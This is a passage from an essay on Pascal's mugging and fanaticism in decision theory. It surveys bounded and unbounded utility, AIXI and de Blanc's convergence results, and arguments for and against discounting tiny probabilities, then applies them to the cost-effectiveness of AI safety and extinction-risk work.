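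This agent faces the problem even without a mugger, because it already considers hypotheses with enormous payoffs whenever it makes a choice. A mugger would only draw attention to one of them. The agent doesn't necessarily hand over its wallet, because if the expected utility of every act is undefined, the rule cannot rank paying above refusing, or having lunch above jumping off a bridge.

The 1/*x*² rule was more than enough against a single promise, but it can fail when an agent has to add up every possibility. Suppose there is a separate hypothesis for each whole number of Utils, *x*, with probability 0.1/*x*². The contributions to expected utility are then 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

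Yudkowsky's remedy combines a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. If the agent divides the probability of each hypothesis by the amount at stake, each term of the sum is no larger than the hypothesis's complexity weight, and those weights add up to at most 1. The leverage penalty alone would not be enough, because infinitely many hypotheses could each contribute the same amount. The combination avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating its first condition, which means that some hypotheses must have probabilities below any limit a program could calculate. The agent in *Pascal's Muggle* could never come to believe these hypotheses.

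De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and care about the whole sequence of their perceptions. If the utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite. If the function also has no lower limit, the expected utility is undefined. He writes that an agent could avoid this by caring about something other than its own perceptions, having an uncomputable utility function, or considering fewer hypotheses, but suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound its utility. LessWrong's entry on Pascal's mugging cautions that the theorem does not prove that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. The theorem covers only agents that meet its conditions, and a person considering a handful of hypotheses does not meet them.

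### A ceiling on utility

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an agent that considers every computable world. It gives more weight to simpler environments and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no computer can run AIXI exactly. Today's language models are not agents of this kind. AIXI normally avoids de Blanc's problem because its rewards have an upper limit and it discounts later ones, so its total reward is bounded.

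Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. To guarantee that it has a best policy, they require its utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of its history nearly determines how good the whole history is. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a standard theorem implies that any such function is bounded, so their generalisation does not cover unbounded utility.

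Boundedness alone does not guarantee a best policy, as one of their examples shows. An agent can press a button once, and it receives 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. The reward is always less than 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, so no policy is best. The agent is in much the same position as the first player in Baumann's Very Simple Game.

A ceiling on utility protects Pascal if it is low enough given his credence. A limit of 10¹⁵ Utils protects him at his original odds, but at odds of 10⁻¹⁰ the mugger could still make an offer worth nearly 100,000 Utils in expectation. The ceiling also has a drawback. Suppose the value of *x* happy days levels off smoothly towards 10¹⁵ Utils, following the formula 10¹⁵ × *x*/(*x* + 10¹⁵). Pascal would then prefer 10¹⁸ happy days for certain to a 99.8% chance of a thousand times as many, because he is already so close to the ceiling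 that the extra days hardly matter.

This is more disturbing when the days belong to other people. In a reply to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post, its author says that helping 2*N* people should be worth twice as much as helping *N*, which makes utility unbounded if *N* has no limit. If utility has a ceiling, the value of saving a million people depends on how well things are already going elsewhere, and could be close to nothing.

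Unbounded utility also causes practical problems. Another commenter on the post quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who became unhappy with unbounded utility while trying to answer questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. He could not get coherent answers from a utility function that simply added up people. A ceiling on utility gives the agent definite expected utilities to compare without requiring it to disbelieve strong evidence. That makes a ceiling the more attractive fix for a machine with a complexity prior, although its designers would have to decide how much good is enough. It doesn't show that Baumann is right, because a ceiling stops the mugger even if the probability never falls.

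## Fanaticism where nobody chooses the payoff

Suppose Pascal finds a machine instead of a mugger. For 10 livres, the machine will toss a fair coin 53 times, and if every toss lands heads, Pascal wins 10¹⁸ happy days. He has checked the coin and is certain he will get the prize if he wins. The chance of 53 heads in a row is 1/2⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to his credence in the mugger. His expected gain is about 111 − 1 = 110 Utils, so under expected utility theory he should play.

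Baumann's reply can't help Pascal here. Pascal may have reason to doubt a man more when the man promises more, but the size of the prize doesn't affect how the coin lands. If the prize rises to 10³⁰ days, the chance of winning is still 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding more tosses wouldn't save Pascal's money either, because a bigger prize would make up for the lower chance of winning.

Baumann answers the question of how likely a stranger is to keep his promise, but not the question of what to choose once you know that a probability is tiny. In real life, Pascal would doubt that any machine could deliver 10¹⁸ happy days, and he might doubt it more as the prize grew. The example rules out these doubts to isolate the question of what to choose.

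Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, gives a more realistic case. A warlord is holding back medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. The chance of snow doesn't depend on how many children are ill. Kaczmarek would pay and expects many people would agree, so it isn't obvious that we should always turn down long shots.

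### Wilkinson's case for the long shot

Wilkinson defends fanaticism in moral choices. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your donation would make the research succeed and allow infinitely many blissful lives. His argument would also work with a large enough finite number. His own intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

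He doesn't assume that we should maximise expected value. His simplest argument, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, needs only two principles. One is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The other, which he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight proportional cut in its probability.

Saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with probability 0.999999² seems better still, and so on. After about 37 million steps, the probability of saving anyone is below 10⁻¹⁶. If every step is an improvement, transitivity implies that this final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. More steps can make the probability arbitrarily small.

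The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* applies the same reasoning to your own life. Each trade makes your happy life ten times as long and cuts your chance of getting it by 0.1%. After about 50,000 trades, your chance is less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die soon. You could have stopped earlier with a more than 99% chance of living ten billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that we have to choose between three unattractive views. We can be reckless and accept every trade. We can be timid, and at some point refuse a vastly better prize because it is very slightly less likely. Or we can give up transitivity. Wilkinson admits that some readers will think timidity is only a minor drawback, so he adds further arguments.

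One argument concerns scale. Wilkinson thinks that multiplying the value of every outcome in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. If you reject fanaticism, you must either give up this principle or let your judgments depend on minute differences in probability. In the second case, there will be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

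His last argument concerns events that your choice cannot affect. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an enormous number, and you think no number would make the long shot better. If value adds up across all lives, the total value of the world includes the value of lives in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation we know little about. You might be so unsure how good those lives were that your estimates of their total value differ by billions of lives' worth.

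Saving one life makes the difference between the world reaching a given total value and missing it only if the world would otherwise fall short by one life or less. A large enough long shot makes the difference one time in a billion whenever the world would fall short at all. If your uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. It is then the better choice under stochastic dominance, a principle that even most opponents of expected value accept. For a certain kind of distribution with very thick tails, the uncertainty needs a spread of only about a billion lives.

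But if you studied the Indus Valley until you knew exactly how good those lives had been, you would go back to denying that the long shot was better, whatever you found. So you now have to make a choice that you know you would reject if you learned more. You could avoid this by letting a known amount of past value affect how you rank the two options, but then whether to save a life today could depend on how well things went in ancient Egypt.

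These arguments are about the value of the world as a whole, and Wilkinson is less confident about choices that affect only the person choosing. He finds Bostrom's dialogue "compelling" for such choices. He grants that someone deciding about their own life has an apparently good reason to care how that life actually goes, and not just what would work out best over endless repetitions. His defence of fanaticism therefore doesn't require Pascal to buy happy days from a mugger. It is a bigger problem for someone facing Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people's lives.

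### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton takes the opposite view. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Maximising expected utility works well if you can repeat a gamble often enough for the wins to make up for the losses. But at Pascal's odds, Pascal would need to meet about 10 quadrillion muggers to expect one of them to keep his promise, which is far more than he could meet in one lifetime.

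The obvious difficulty is choosing a probability threshold. The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* mentions that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand. It is hard to see why a probability just above that threshold should count in full while one just below it counts for nothing.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists arbitrariness among the main objections to rounding down. It also distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds of 53 heads, from low credences that reflect our uncertainty about how the world works. Someone who rounded down only such credences could ignore the mugger's claim to magic and still play the coin game. This rule would resolve Bostrom's case but not fanaticism about known odds.

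Another problem is that you can divide a risk into pieces. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of failing on any given day is about 1 in 36,500. Under Buffon's threshold, you should worry about the dam when planning for the year but never on any particular day. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* develops the natural reply, which is to judge the total risk rather than each piece. That works for the dam, where one person can add up the days, but it is less clear what to add up when a million people each contribute a tiny amount to the same risk.

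Outcomes can also be divided until each one is improbable. Pruss (2022) describes a game in which you receive a random whole number of dollars between −1 and a large number *N*. If *N* is a million, the average payout is about $500,000, and the most you can lose is a dollar. Yet each outcome has a probability of about one in a million, so if you ignore every improbable outcome, you have none left to consider.

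A more careful rule ignores only the most extreme outcomes, such as the best and worst 0.01%. Under this rule, you would play Pruss's game and refuse Pascal's. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule of this sort leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows how such a circle can arise. In a simplified version, there are 1,000 equally likely ways the world might turn out, and you think a 1-in-1,000 chance is too small to outweigh a sure benefit. I offer you an extra happy day however the world turns out, but you lose 1,000 happy days if it turns out the first way. You accept. I then make the same offer for the second way, the third, and so on. After 1,000 trades you have gained and lost 1,000 days in every case, so you are back where you started, although you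 thought each trade was an improvement.

If you ignore only much smaller probabilities, it takes many more trades to complete the circle. Tarsney accepts that this makes the problem less pressing but still considers it a serious drawback. He concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to long shots, and that both complete fanaticism and its complete rejection are irrational.

### Whether a fanatic has to pay the mugger

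Kaczmarek thinks philosophers have been wrong to treat fanaticism and muggings as a single problem. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits our understanding of how the world works. If a man in the street saved a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, we would have to abandon that understanding. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore "outlandish" outcomes, which could happen only if theories to which we give very little credence were true. A fanatic could then refuse the mugger and still accept the warlord's offer.

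Unlike Baumann's reply, this proposal doesn't depend on the probability falling as the promised payoff grows. Pascal could give the mugger the same 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping any promise, however large, and still ignore him. But the proposal doesn't protect Pascal against the coin machine, because he is sure it would pay the prize if he won, and a run of heads is not outlandish.

But Kaczmarek still needs to say how little credence is little enough, so the problem of the arbitrary threshold now applies to theories instead of outcomes. Kaczmarek also points out that if ignoring such outcomes is optional, you could choose the worse of two outlandish bets. Suppose both are equally likely to pay, but one has twice the prize. You could ignore the larger prize and count the smaller one. A rule that required you to ignore both would prevent this.

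### A mugger without magic

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a descendant of Pascal meets a stranger in a pub. The stranger uses published estimates to convince him that the Earth could support about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives, then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save everyone by buying the stranger a pint.

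Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the pint one in a million. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹⁵, so buying the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the paper prints 200), and he buys the pint.

Pascal knows the payoff before he names any probability, so the stranger isn't exploiting the order of play this time. The stranger also can't raise the payoff at will, because it comes from estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable. If Pascal had named a probability of 10⁻³⁰, those ten quadrillion lives would have been worth almost nothing in expectation.

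Baumann's point still applies to the story about the brewery. A man who wants a free drink has a reason to invent a story with the highest stakes he can think of, so the mention of human extinction is some evidence against this one. Pascal's two credences are also guesses. The literature supports the figure for future lives, but it gives Pascal no reason to think that a pint of beer has a one-in-a-million chance of saving them.

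Balfour's stranger then makes the more worrying claim that Pascal will go on being mugged by the future itself. If Pascal drives to one shop rather than another, he might pass a diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Nobody has promised him anything or chosen the stakes, so he can't question anyone's motives. Pascal replies with an equally silly story about the other shop and hopes that the two risks cancel out, much as Hiller and Hasan's imagined rewards do. The stranger answers, much as Yudkowsky does, that the two are unlikely to balance exactly. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ in probability amounts to ten expected lives.

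Tarsney offers a partial way out, using the same kind of uncertainty as Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. Roughly, stochastic dominance favours a long shot over a sure benefit if the long shot's probability is greater than the sure benefit divided by the spread of your uncertainty about the rest of the world. With a spread of a billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would beat saving one life for certain. If the chance were 10⁻¹⁵, stochastic dominance would not settle the choice, and someone who isn't a fanatic could ignore that chance. But the sure benefit of a trip to the shops is much smaller than a life, so the cutoff there is lower.

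### The charge against AI safety

Critics of work to prevent an AI catastrophe sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging, because they think it means giving up real benefits for a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss. The usual reply is that the chance isn't tiny. Tarsney cites a 2023 forecasting project with 80 specialists in existential risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. After the two groups had exchanged arguments, the median probability they gave to human extinction before 2100 was 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters.

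These figures cover every cause of extinction, and the gap between the two groups' estimates shows how uncertain the figures are. But even if AI accounted for only a hundredth of the lower figure, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, a trillion times the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that someone who ignores very small probabilities can still prioritize the far future, since the risk of extinction this century is well above any reasonable threshold.

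One person's effect on the risk is much smaller. Tarsney uses an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar reduced the risk equally, a $3,500 donation would reduce it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tarsney's more cautious figures, for preventing engineered pandemics, imply a reduction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar, which is less than Pascal's credence in the mugger. The same kind of calculation applies to a donation to AI safety.

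A donation isn't like paying the mugger just because its effect is tiny. One vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, but it can be worth casting because the result affects so many people. On the more optimistic estimate, $100 billion would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. That is less than the roughly $3,500 a good public health charity spends to save a life, even without counting future generations.

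On the cautious estimate, work on preventing extinction costs about $3 million per expected life saved among people now alive, so the health charity is a far better choice. Extinction work is the better choice only if we also count people who might live later. With 10¹⁷ future lives, it would save about four lives per dollar in expectation. This argument rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an immense payoff, and so does the case for any AI safety project that is very unlikely to make a difference.

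Critics can reply that humanity may not last long enough for so many people to live. Tarsney describes a common answer that our descendants might settle other star systems and create vastly more lives, and that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of this would keep the expected value enormous. Baumann's question applies again here, because the person making the argument can choose how large a future to include in the calculation. Someone who gives a certain credence to a future of 10¹⁷ lives need not give the same credence to one a billion billion times larger.
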